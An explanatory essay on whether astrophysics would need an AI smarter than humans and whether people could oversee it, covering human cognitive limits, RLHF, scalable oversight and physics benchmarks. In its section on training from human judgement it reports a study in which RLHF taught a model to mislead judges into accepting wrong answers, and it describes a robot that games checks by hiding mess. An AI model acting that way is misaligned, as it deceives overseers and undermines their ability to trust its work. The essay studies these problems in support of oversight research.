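# Would astrophysics need an AI far smarter than humans, and could people oversee it?

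## What is the argument, and why astrophysics?

Astrophysics is the branch of physics that studies stars, planets, galaxies and the matter between them. Cosmology, which overlaps with it, studies the history and make-up of the whole universe. Both fields have problems that have gone unsolved for decades, and some scientists and AI researchers expect that only an artificial intelligence more capable than any human expert will solve them. If they are right, people would receive answers that no person could have produced and that perhaps no person could check. An overseer, meaning a person or group with whatever tools they have, would still have to decide whether to accept those answers.

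The daily work of astrophysicists is mostly inference from faint signals. These signals are light, including radio waves and X-rays, as well as some particles and gravitational waves, which are ripples in space itself. Observers build instruments, record the signals and separate them from noise. Theorists write down equations for the objects that might have sent them. Others use the equations to run computer simulations, for instance to see whether a cloud of gas turns into anything like a real galaxy. Astrophysicists then compare the results with the observations to estimate an object's mass, distance and age, and how certain those estimates are. Stella Offner, an astronomer at the University of Texas at Austin, has written about what AI might add to analysis and discovery in this work, and about the roadblocks to "fully AI-integrated astronomy".

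### The argument in steps

The argument below is a reconstruction from the writings of astronomers, philosophers and alignment researchers (people who study how to make AI systems do what their users intend). No single author makes the whole argument, and most hold only part of it. The right-hand column gives the questions for testing each step.

| Step | Claim | Questions that test it |
|---|---|---|
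| 1 | Some problems exceed what humans can work out. | Could parts of physics lie beyond human understanding? |
| 2 | People want those problems solved. | Is a correct answer enough if nobody understands it? |
| 3 | Only a superhuman system could solve them. | How far can today's AI do astrophysics? Must a system able to do this work be a general agent? |
| 4 | People who cannot do the work may be unable to check it. | Why is work beyond human ability hard to check? What does a machine-checked proof settle? How can claims about the universe be tested without following the reasoning? |
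| 5 | So ordinary oversight fails just where the system is most useful. | Can other AI systems help people judge the work? Can people trust the system when they cannot judge its answers? |

Steps 1 to 3 are about the need for such a system, and steps 4 and 5 are about control over it. Someone can accept the need without accepting that control would be a problem. For example, an astronomer may believe that only a machine will ever find the right theory of dark matter, the unseen substance whose gravity holds galaxies together, and also believe that ordinary observations will show whether the machine's theory is right. In step 4, people only "may" be unable to check such work. If they are unable to check it only sometimes, then oversight fails only sometimes, and step 5 is worded too strongly.

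"Superhuman" in step 3 means better at a given kind of work than the best human experts. A system can be superhuman narrowly, in one field, or generally, in nearly all. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a scale of AI performance that lists these narrow systems at its top level: AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the game-playing programs AlphaZero and Stockfish. It lists no general system at that level. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a very high standard for a general system. It would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so across virtually all fields of human activity. They write that current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, and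 that even a system that exceeded their standard would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. As written, step 3 requires only a narrowly superhuman system. Whether a narrow system could do the job is a separate question, and much of the worry about control depends on the answer.

### How a problem can exceed people

Step 1 treats several difficulties as one. Sometimes there is too much data. A telescope that photographs the whole visible sky every few nights records more galaxies than any team could inspect one by one, although a student could classify any one of them. Sometimes there are too many steps. A physicist could calculate by hand how gravity moves two particles, but could never finish the same arithmetic for the billions of particles that gravity draws into galaxies. And sometimes the concepts may be too hard to grasp. Rees (2014), in *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding*,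 suspected that some aspects of reality lie beyond the human mind. If he is right, the theory that would reconcile Einstein's smooth space with the graininess of the quantum world could be an example.

Some of these difficulties support the argument much more than others. Ordinary computers have handled large data sets and long calculations for decades, and few people worried about oversight because people wrote the programs, understood their rules and could inspect a sample of the results. Larger data sets and longer calculations by themselves require faster computers, but concepts that no human can hold would require something else. The step from 1 to 3 looks strongest when it rests on such concepts, though the evidence is also thinnest there.

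Producing an answer, checking it and understanding it are also separate abilities. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier produced an answer when he worked out, from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, where an unknown planet ought to be. Johann Galle checked it by pointing a telescope at the spot, and he found Neptune on the first night without needing to follow the calculation. In the case of Mercury, understanding came later. Its orbit swivels slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, and for half a century astronomers could measure the excess and project it forward without knowing the reason. Einstein's general relativity explained the excess in 1915, and that understanding also let physicists apply the same theory to problems that had nothing to do with Mercury.

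Step 2 is vague about which of these things people want. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) imagines an oracle that gives correct answers without reasons. The paper argues that most people would use the answers, and should, but that the world would lose durable, collective human understanding, which the paper counts among the indispensable aims of science. A reader who agrees will say that the oracle has not fully solved anything. The thought experiment also takes it as given that the oracle is right. Nobody can take this as given for a real system, so step 4 has to address whether the system's answers are correct.

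Neptune counts against step 4 because checking the work was far easier than doing it. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains, including academic research. For example, a spectator can see who is winning a match without being able to play, and a buyer can choose a phone without being able to build one. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, grants that oversight takes less work than generation where a bounded check exists. But it argues that AI is most useful for ill-structured modelling, unfamiliar problems and research-level argument, where no such check exists and the verifier needs the full competence that the machine was meant to replace. The dispute over step 4 is therefore largely about how many problems are, like Neptune, much easier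 to check than to solve.

People may come to depend on an AI system even if they cannot check many of its answers. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) describes how a model used in science, finance or military logistics could be right often enough to become indispensable, even though the institutions using it cannot fully examine its reasoning. People would then trust its answers to questions they cannot check because it has a good record on questions they can.

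### Training on human judgement

The "ordinary oversight" of step 5 is mainly human feedback training, in which developers train a model to produce answers that human raters judge to be good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual procedure. It begins with a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage. Developers first train it to imitate example answers. The model then produces several answers to the same question, and raters choose the ones they prefer, which is easier than writing a perfect answer. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, an optimisation procedure adjusts the language model until its answers score higher.

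The reward model is where the raters' limits enter. Developers commonly fit it with what statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, as *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers. The model assumes that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent; a one-point lead for A gives 73 per cent, and a two-point lead 88 per cent. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. The formula has no term for whether A is correct, so correctness affects the scores only through the raters' preference for correct answers.

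Suppose A is right and B is wrong, but raters cannot tell. If they split evenly, the two answers get equal scores, and the last stage of training does not favour the right one. If B is better written and raters choose it 60 per cent of the time, B scores about 0.4 points higher, and the optimisation moves the model towards answers like B. Confusion among raters only adds noise, but a preference for impressive wrong answers trains the model to produce them.

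There is experimental evidence for the second effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) put a model through a standard version of this training and asked people to judge its answers, typically within three to ten minutes. The tasks were programming problems and questions about long texts, all with known answers. The training made the model better at convincing the judges but no better at the tasks. The judges' false positive rate (how often they accepted wrong answers) rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. These judges were short of time, and a patient expert might have caught many of the errors. The study therefore shows that this training can exploit a rater's blind spots, whatever causes them, but not how large a professional astrophysicist's blind spots would be.

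Developers can do without raters when a computer can verify the answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* also describes this method, in which a verification function replaces the reward model and the language model earns a reward only for a verifiably correct response. It has worked well for mathematical problem-solving. It suits a textbook exercise on orbits, because the trainer has the ground truth, meaning the correct answer known independently of the system, but it doesn't suit a question about the nature of dark matter, because there is no known answer to check against.

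In Leike's chart of the resulting gap, the difficulty of the tasks that systems can tackle rises as AI progresses, but the difficulty of the tasks that humans can reliably evaluate does not. He expected human feedback training to start failing around the point where the two lines cross.

### Where scalable oversight comes from

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let overseers judge the work of systems that are better at the task than they are. The phrase originally had a more modest meaning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that cleans an office. Its trainers would like to reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody has hours to spend on every training example. They rely instead on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, which a robot can pass by hiding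 the mess under a rug. The user is able to judge whether the office is clean and lacks only the time. To save time, the paper proposes letting the system see its true reward on a small fraction of its attempts and having it learn which quick checks predict that reward. As a first experiment, it suggests simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, with a reward on a random tenth of the attempts.

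Two years later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) considered a harder case, in which an agent (an AI system that pursues a goal by acting over many steps) makes a surprising move that might be brilliant or might exploit a bug in its simulator. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) then gave the term its current meaning, the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The concern had shifted from overseers' limited time to their limited ability. Surveys now list both problems. *AI Alignment* (2023), for example, names the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people must evaluate.

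Bowman and colleagues also wanted to study the problem before any broadly superhuman system existed, so they took up sandwiching, a design that had been proposed earlier but not tested. Researchers pick a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only mark the result at the end. In a simplified first trial, participants could only chat with the model, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. Participants answered either specialised exam questions or, within a five-minute limit, questions about a story of about 5,000 words. With the model's help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

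The trial was small, with five people and 100 questions for each task, and the researchers excluded one participant per task who did far better than the rest without help. A larger limitation is that sandwiching needs someone who knows more than the model, or at least an answer key. Neither exists for a cosmology problem that defeats every human, so a method that passed the test would have to keep working where nobody could repeat the test.

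Later work has tried to quantify that extrapolation. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models how the chance of successful oversight depends on the capabilities of the overseer and the system being overseen, and fits the model to games between unequal players. But according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

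Bodkin and colleagues also return to the worry of 2016. They argue that the volume of AI-written code, which now makes up most of the new code at several leading companies, threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before any of it becomes too hard for experts to understand. If the same holds in astrophysics, AI could produce more readable analyses than people can check before it produces any theory they can't understand, and the problem described in step 5 could arise before step 1 was true.

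## Could parts of physics lie beyond human understanding?

Step 1 of the argument is that some problems exceed what humans can work out, but writers who defend or attack this claim often mean different things by it. It could mean that people would never find the right theory of some part of nature, whatever tools they had. It could mean that people might obtain the right theory, perhaps from a machine, but not understand it. Or it could mean only that the work would take people too long. These claims need separate evidence, and the first is much harder to establish than the last.

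### The case for limits

Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, notes that the human brain has changed little since humanity's remote ancestors lived on the African savannah, and that it evolved to cope with things of roughly human size. He finds it remarkable that such a brain can make sense of atoms and galaxies at all. He suspects that parts of reality are beyond it, just as Euclid's geometry is beyond other primates, and that understanding them might require a "post-human intellect".

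Rees argues that people may be unable to grasp something even if a computer can calculate it. His example is the Mandelbrot set, a shape generated by a very short rule. The rule treats each point on a plane as a complex number c, starts with z = 0, and repeatedly replaces z with z² + c. The point belongs to the set if z does not grow without limit. A computer can easily draw the set, but nobody could picture its endlessly detailed outline from the rule alone, the way someone who knows some geometry can picture a circle from its equation. Rees also argues that using a computer to track every atom in a wave would not explain why the wave breaks, because the explanation treats the water as a continuous fluid and uses concepts such as turbulence, which do not apply to single atoms.

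Both examples show that calculating differs from understanding, but neither involves something people cannot understand. Once a computer had drawn the Mandelbrot set, mathematicians could study it, and they have proved theorems about it, such as that it is all in one piece. Rees calls the example trivial. It counters the reply about computers, but it is not an example of a theory beyond human understanding.

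McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989) precisely defines what it means for a theory to be beyond a mind's understanding. He calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a theory if and only if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that theory. Closure therefore depends on the kind of mind, so monkeys may understand things that rats cannot, and people things that monkeys cannot. Something can be closed to a mind and still be an ordinary part of nature, like electrons, which presumably no monkey can conceive of. A mind may also recognise a problem while being closed to its solution. McGinn imagines a creature that can form ideas only of what it has perceived. It would notice that the behaviour of matter needed explaining, but it could never think of atoms, so it would never find the explanation.

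McGinn used the definition to argue that people are closed to the explanation of consciousness. Part of his case is that introspection gives people direct access to their experiences but not to what ties them to the brain. This does not apply to dark matter or quantum gravity, which nobody knows by introspection. In a footnote he suggests that the more arcane parts of cosmology and quantum theory may lie "just within the bounds of human intelligibility". His later work supports pessimism about physics even less. According to *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020), McGinn came to hold that people understand things by breaking them down into basic elements that interact according to laws, and that consciousness resists this treatment. Physicists have had most of their success by breaking nature down in this way.

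Stephen Hawking's 1980 inaugural lecture at Cambridge, reprinted in *Black Holes and Baby Universes, and Other Essays* (1994), was optimistic about human understanding. Hawking thought physicists might have a complete theory of the basic interactions by the end of the century. His candidate was N = 8 supergravity, which would join gravity to the other forces. He turned to machines only in the last lines, on what he called a slightly alarmist note. Computers still needed human minds to direct them, he said, but if their rapid development continued, they might well take over theoretical physics altogether.

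Hawking expected machines to overtake physicists, which could happen even if physicists were able to understand everything. He did not argue that the final theory would be too deep for people. His prediction of when the theory would be found proved wrong, as had two earlier predictions he mentioned, including Max Born's remark in the late 1920s that physics would be over in six months. Such failures are weak evidence of a limit on human thought, since a problem can stay unsolved for lack of an experiment as well as for lack of an idea.

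Noah Smith, an economist and blogger, proposes a different kind of limit in Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude*. He argues that human science works by compression, reducing a phenomenon such as the conservation of momentum to a formula that is short enough to teach and easy to use. But some regularities may be stable and useful yet too complicated for a person to hold in mind or even notice. Smith's example is the language model, which produces human language although nobody has written down simple laws of how language works. He expects AI to find and apply such patterns in fields like materials science and biology, but thinks it probably won't be able to explain them to people.

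Computer scientists can make this suggestion more precise by using the length of the shortest program that reproduces a set of data. The Mandelbrot set looks complicated, but a tiny program can generate it. A long record of coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself, so there is no pattern in it to find. Smith's regularities would lie between these extremes. Their shortest description would be much shorter than the data, and therefore useful for prediction, but far too long for a person to take in.

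Nothing rules out such regularities, but it would be hard to know that we had found one. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can establish that a description is the shortest possible. Astronomers once predicted the positions of the planets with an elaborate system of circles upon circles, which Kepler replaced with three short laws. A machine's vast formula for how galaxies form might also have a short equivalent that neither people nor the machine had found.

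### Deutsch's argument from universality

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues that no concept is beyond human understanding. His reasoning begins with a result that Alan Turing published in 1937. Turing argued that a single programmable machine could carry out any algorithm. A column in Quanta Magazine (2015) notes that the machine would need enough memory and time. Deutsch builds on Turing's result in Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*.

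1. The human brain is a universal computer in Turing's sense.
2. It can therefore run any program that any other computer can run, and its only hardware limits are speed and memory.
3. People can extend both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
4. Suppose that extraterrestrials had special brain tissue for a concept beyond quantum mechanics. This tissue could only be another computer, so an artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job in a human brain.
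5. So no other being can grasp a concept that is closed in principle to people.

Deutsch names Rees as the target of the fourth step. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he makes the broader claim that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can explain anything that can be explained. Readers debate the book in the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*.

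The weak point is the condition about memory and time. Deutsch accepts that it matters for some calculations. He grants that many travelling salesman problems, which ask for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, would take longer to solve than the universe will last. With 30 cities there are about 4 × 10³⁰ possible trips, and a machine that tried a billion of them every second would need some ten thousand times the present age of the universe. Better methods solve problems of this size quickly by exploiting structure instead of trying every trip. An unaided person would run out of time much sooner than a machine. One elementary step every second for 80 years comes to about 2.5 billion steps, which a laptop can do in roughly a second.

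Commenters in the discussion object that a cap on memory also limits which theories a person can entertain, so a limit of quantity becomes a limit of kind. Deutsch would reply with his third step, that people can add more hardware. But if the hardware stays outside the head, the person and the computer may produce the answer together while the person understands none of it. One commenter imagines having unlimited time to work out a gigantic value of a mathematical function by hand, and ending up with no sense of what the result means. If the hardware became part of the person's mind, that person might understand the theory, but might still be unable to explain it to anyone without the same addition.

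An enlarged person of this kind sounds very much like the post-human intellect Rees had in mind. Deutsch and Rees disagree less than they appear to, because Deutsch is describing what people could become, while Rees means people as they are now. Someone who has to decide next year whether to accept a machine's theory will have roughly the brain Rees describes.

Universality also concerns which programs a machine can run, not which ones it has. A laptop can run any chess program, but it can't play chess until someone installs one. To get from universal computation to universal explanation, Deutsch must add the claim that human thought can reach every explanation, which Turing's result does not contain. That claim is also hard to test because, as a commenter in the same discussion points out, if no human can think of something, no human can offer it as a counterexample.

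### Tools, writing and other people

Boudry and colleagues, two philosophers and a physicist, defend human prospects without relying on universality. They first distinguish two kinds of closure. Under representational closure, people cannot form an accurate theory of some part of the world. Under imaginative closure, they have the theory but can't grasp it intuitively. Mathematicians can calculate the edges and symmetries of a tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube, but probably none of them can picture one. Physicists are in a similar position with quantum mechanics, which gives extremely accurate predictions but is notoriously hard to make sense of.

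This distinction shows a gap in McGinn's argument that Vlerick and Boudry (2017) had already pointed out in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*. McGinn describes how people's heads spin when they think about mind and brain. But bewilderment reflects the limits of what people can imagine, and quantum physicists have built a successful theory despite it.

Boudry and colleagues also object that pessimists consider only the unaided brain. People can't see X-rays or feel gravitational waves, but instruments turn both into something they can read. Writing extends memory, and mathematics and computers let scientists model a climate that no one could model in their head. People also extend their understanding by working together. Probably no single scientist understands every detail of how physicists discovered the Higgs boson (a particle found in 2012), but the scientific community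 does. The paper argues that because people can combine these aids and keep inventing new ones, pessimists bear the burden of proving that no possible combination could ever help.

A thought experiment in the paper illustrates the danger of pessimism. Alien anthropologists visit Earth 40,000 years ago and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time or quantum waves, because they evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity. The aliens would have been wrong, even though their account of human biology was correct. Even intuition improves with practice. Students of quantum mechanics have to trust the mathematics, but experts often sense that a result is wrong before they can say why.

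This record is encouraging but selective, because it includes only theories that people managed to find. A theory that was beyond everybody would appear only as an unsolved problem, and physics has several of those. Nobody has shown that some combination of aids will always be enough, either.

Collaboration is limited too, because it works only when a problem divides into parts that one person can understand. In the search for the Higgs boson, one group could understand the magnets, another the statistics and another the theory, and each could give the others results they could use. The regularities that Smith describes might not divide this way. Boudry and colleagues allow for something similar when they write that eventually perhaps nobody will be able to understand some theories.

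They also count computers among the aids. If a superhuman AI found the theory of dark matter and no person could have found it without the AI, that would be another success for extended minds. Their optimism about science is therefore compatible with step 3 of the argument, the claim that only a superhuman system could solve some problems.

### The comparison with animals

Rees's primates, McGinn's monkeys and the dog that Smith says will never understand quantum mechanics all suggest that some truths are beyond people, just as human science is beyond animals. But the comparison begs the question when used as evidence that people can't understand a particular theory, because it assumes that humans are one more rung on a ladder of ever more capable minds. Boudry and colleagues propose that people may instead have crossed a threshold. An adding machine has rigid limits, but the digital computer,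 which descends from such machines, lacks only the resources for some tasks. Language and culture may have made a similar difference to human thought. Deutsch goes further and guesses that even an ape's brain could run a human intellect if someone rewired it neuron by neuron, which would mean that apes mainly lack the program.

The threshold is also an assumption, and the comparison with monkeys still has some force as a warning. Monkeys cannot understand many truths, and as far as anyone can tell they don't notice. An animal can therefore be clever and successful without being able to understand everything about the world. People can state their unsolved problems and monkeys can't, but this doesn't show that people can solve them, because McGinn's creature without the concept of an atom could state its problems too.

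### When nothing is closed but the work takes too long

Boudry and colleagues expect that if science reaches a limit, progress will slow gradually rather than stop abruptly, with each advance taking more effort than the last. They quote Max Planck, a founder of quantum theory, who observed that every scientific advance makes the next task harder and increases the need to divide the labour.

The economist Benjamin Jones calls one cause of this the burden of knowledge. Each generation has to learn what earlier ones discovered before it can add anything, and this takes longer as knowledge grows. *Age and Great Invention* (2005), his study of twentieth-century Nobel laureates and great inventors, found that the age at which they did their famous work rose by about six years over the century. By the end of the century, they also began producing major ideas about eight years later in life than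 their predecessors had at its start, and they did not make up for the delay by being more productive beyond early middle age. An eight-year delay would shorten a forty-year creative career by a fifth. In a companion paper on patent holders, Jones found that inventors were specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams, as one would expect if each person could master a smaller share of what was known.

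These figures cover many fields, and some of the delay may have arisen because universities lengthened their degrees for other reasons. Still, the mechanism doesn't depend on speculation about alien concepts. It affects people and machines differently, because a student must spend years learning what a retiring physicist knew, while engineers can copy a trained AI system, along with everything it has learnt, in far less time.

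### What is left of step 1

None of these arguments establishes that physics contains a theory no human could ever reach. Rees and McGinn show that it might, but Deutsch and Boudry and colleagues show that nobody is entitled to be confident that it does, although Deutsch's argument relies partly on letting people become something other than they are now. Smith gives the best reason to take the middle claim seriously, that people might have a correct theory and be unable to make sense of it. His examples, though, come from materials science and biology, and Rees also thinks the complexity of living things is a more daunting problem than the very large or the very small. Complex parts of astrophysics, such as galaxy formation, are therefore better candidates for a theory people can't make sense of than the basic laws are. Jones's figures support the claim that people could do the work but too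 slowly, and so does Hawking's remark about computers if it is read as a forecast about speed.

The rest of the argument needs only the weaker claims. If the work is merely slow, people might still prefer a machine's answer this decade to working it out themselves over several generations. They could follow the machine's reasoning in principle, but checking it properly might take almost as long as doing the work. If people can use the theory but not grasp it, they could compare its predictions with observations but would have to do without the explanation.

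### Limits that bind machines as well

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, whom Boudry and colleagues count among the pessimists, argued that any finite thinking system has a built-in structure that restricts the thoughts it can have. If he was right, even an AI without the limits of human brains would be unable to understand some things, though perhaps not the same things as people.

Chaos sets a firmer limit. Heninger and Johnson, in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, point out that in a chaotic system small uncertainties grow exponentially, so that

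error after time t = error now × e^(λt)

where λ measures how fast the system magnifies errors. The time for which a forecast remains useful therefore depends on the logarithm of the initial precision, and even huge improvements in measurement buy little. The inner planets are an astronomical example. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar found that errors in their calculated positions grow roughly tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would grow within 100 million years to about 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only some 30 million years, however intelligent the forecaster.

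Heninger and Johnson add that the statistics of chaotic motion are often predictable even when the details are not, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. Some of their readers object that an intelligent system would steer events instead of forecasting them. The objection is partly right about pinball, one of the examples in the exchange, but astrophysicists mostly study things nobody can steer.

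Missing data is a more common obstacle. Rees explains in an essay for Prospect that astronomers can see only a finite number of galaxies, because light from beyond a certain distance has not had time to reach the Earth. They would expect far more galaxies beyond that horizon. He doesn't think this puts the unseen regions wholly outside science. Physicists trust what Einstein's theory implies about the insides of black holes because it has passed many tests elsewhere, and they could likewise trust what a well-tested theory implies about regions beyond the horizon. But this works only if someone can carry out the tests. Hawking expected the quantum effects of gravity to become important at energies of about 10²⁸ electronvolts, while the Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful particle accelerator, reaches about 10¹³.

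A complete theory of physics may not exist. In *Godel and the End of Physics* (2002), Hawking abandoned his earlier optimism about finding one and suggested that a finite number of statements might not be enough to describe the universe. He drew a loose analogy with Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. If Hawking's suggestion is right, a machine could not complete the theory either.

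Smith expects that wherever data is sparse, AI will struggle, as people do, to get beyond conjectures and ideas for gathering more data. Dark matter may be an example. Silk (2019), in *The Limits of Our Knowledge*, describes an excess of gamma rays, the most energetic kind of light, from the centre of the Milky Way. Its brightness, its spread across the sky and its range of energies all matched what colliding dark matter particles should produce. He said this was not proof, because astronomers still needed to see a similar signal from nearby dwarf galaxies, which are rich in dark matter, and had not found one. A more intelligent analyst might have thought of a better place to look, but would still have needed a telescope to check it.

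## How far can today's AI do astrophysics?

Some questions in astrophysics require a better telescope, but many depend on what people do with the signals they already have. Astrophysicists sort and measure those signals, calculate what a theory implies, choose which questions to pursue and occasionally propose a new theory. Step 3 of the argument, the claim that only a superhuman system could solve some problems, might hold for one of these activities but not the others.

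### Sorting what telescopes record

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile repeatedly photographs the southern sky with a 3,200-megapixel camera, collecting about 20 terabytes of images a night. Its software subtracts an earlier picture of the same area from each new one and sends out an alert for anything that has moved or changed in brightness. The observatory's designers planned for up to ten million alerts a night. A person who spent ten seconds on each could check 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so checking that many would take about 3,500 people a full working day. By the time they finished, the first hours of an exploding star, which astronomers particularly want to observe, would be over.

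Astronomers can't do this sorting without machines, and machine learning now does much of it. Developers train classifiers on labelled examples to separate supernovae from variable stars, asteroids and camera faults. These programs are narrow, and an astronomer can check the label on any single alert. The main danger is that a classifier will label an unfamiliar kind of object as a familiar one and nobody will look at it again. Inspecting random samples reduces that danger, but a very rare object will probably not be in the sample.

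### Fifty unpublished calculations

Change has been faster in theoretical work. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) collected 57 new problems in high-energy theory and cosmology, ranging from undergraduate exercises to research questions. Models from early 2025 failed to solve most of the research-level problems.

Suvrat Raju, a physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, later gave a leading model a problem he had solved but never published. According to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, the model got it wrong but did better than he had expected. He and a colleague then began asking other physicists for similar problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), published in October and revised in November, presents the resulting set of 50.

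Thirty-two of the paper's 35 authors contributed problems. The organisers asked them for the hardest problems they could think of that related to current research and had answers that were unpublished, easy to verify and hard to guess. Some contributors took a result from their own notes, but more often they altered a calculation from one of their recent papers so that the old answer no longer applied. A world expert could typically solve such a problem within about a day without AI, while experts in neighbouring specialties would need much longer. The set contains no important open problems, because the organisers advised contributors to publish those instead.

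Six of the problems concern gravitation and cosmology. One is about how much quantum fluctuations blur the energy that an observer a light-year away would measure from a burst of radiation. The problems outside these six range from fluid flow and microbial populations to quantum field theory, the framework physicists use to describe particles and forces.

One problem, for example, is to calculate the Page time for a black string, an elongated relative of a black hole. The Page time is roughly when the radiation from an evaporating black hole starts to carry out information about what fell in. A physicist would first find a 2020 paper that does a similar calculation in five dimensions of space and time, then adapt its equations to four. These equations have no exact solution and are difficult to handle at the end points, so the physicist would have to write a program that treats the end points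 separately and solves the rest numerically. Raju, who had co-written the 2020 paper, needed about a day. The team estimates that the few other people able to do it would have needed several days.

Chandra and colleagues tested five models, each inside ordinary commercial software that let it write and run programs. They gave the models no hints. The models could also search the web and read papers in the "realistic" track, but not in the "isolated" track. Most problems had an eight-hour time limit, and there was no limit on cost.

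| Model | Developer | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost with web search | Cost without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $116 | $95 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $240 | $275 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 | $95 | $90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 | $37 | $36 |
| GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 | $312 | $371 |

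The costs cover all 50 problems at the developers' standard rates, although the team used a cheaper subscription for GLM. Astra with web search costs $2.33 per problem, and each problem would take an expert most of a day.

The team ran each model only once on each track, so small differences, such as Astra's lead of three problems over Opus, could be luck. GLM did worse with web access largely because it made a sign error early in a series of linked problems and carried it through the rest. The gap between the strongest and weakest models is too large to be explained by luck. The weaker models also made mistakes that an expert would have noticed. On the black string problem, for example, Gemini and GLM found the 2020 paper and used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

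Web access made little difference, even though many of the problems depend on formulas from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. No physicist knows the literature that broadly, and this knowledge makes the models very good at extending known methods. It is less clear how much it would help with a problem that has no published method.

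One problem, which no model solved, gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it. Raju's team generated the curve from an equation with two unusual features, a time delay and fractional derivatives, which generalise the ordinary rate of change. They concede that this stretches the term "differential equation" and that some would call the question unfair. They kept it because physicists often have to work backwards from imprecise data to the process behind it. Astrophysicists do this all the time, so the one problem that no model solved is of the kind closest to their daily work. But a single trick question is weak evidence that models are bad at such problems in general.

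### Errors in the answer keys

According to unwire.hk, the team first scored Astra at nearly 90 per cent, then gave it the experts' solutions to find out where it had gone wrong. Astra instead pointed to subtle mistakes in the solutions. The experts rechecked and corrected their work, and in every such case arrived at Astra's answer. Chandra and colleagues don't say how many answers they changed, but a rise from nearly 90 to 98 per cent implies about four or five. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who had written one of the faulty solutions, told reporters that he now has Astra check one of his old papers every day and that it has comments on almost all of them.

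There are two reasons for caution about the corrected score. The experts rechecked their solutions because Astra disagreed with them, so they could have missed errors that Astra also made. Some contributors had also used AI tools to solve their own problems, and the team can't rule out that answers leaked to the models' developers this way. In those cases, agreement between the model and the key is not fully independent evidence that both are right. Even so, the answers are long numbers, so two parties are unlikely to reach the same wrong answer by chance.

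The corrections are also relevant to oversight. Astra found errors that specialists had missed in their own fields, but the specialists could follow its objections and check them by redoing the calculations.

Faulty answer keys are common. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026), a study led from Yale University, examined why leading models scored so poorly on physics benchmarks when physicists found them so capable. Professors and graduate researchers reviewed questions in their own specialties from six benchmarks. For four of the benchmarks, they looked at the 250 questions on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. The model had made a real physics mistake on only 12 of them. In the other 238 cases, the question was defective, the official answer was wrong, or the grading program had rejected a correct answer. Across all six benchmarks,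 the reviewers found 19 real mistakes in 308 cases.

One of the model's rejected answers gave the tension in a rope around three balls as P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The official answer, √6P/18, is equal to this, but the grading program compared the two expressions symbol by symbol and gave no credit. Another question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying which of two standard conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

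After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47 to 79 per cent on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. On CritPt, a set of research-style challenges, its score rose from 32 per cent on all 70 challenges to 87.5 per cent on the 54 that the reviewers had checked and kept. The 94.4 per cent reported in The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* is a more generous measure that counts a challenge as solved if any of four attempts succeeds.

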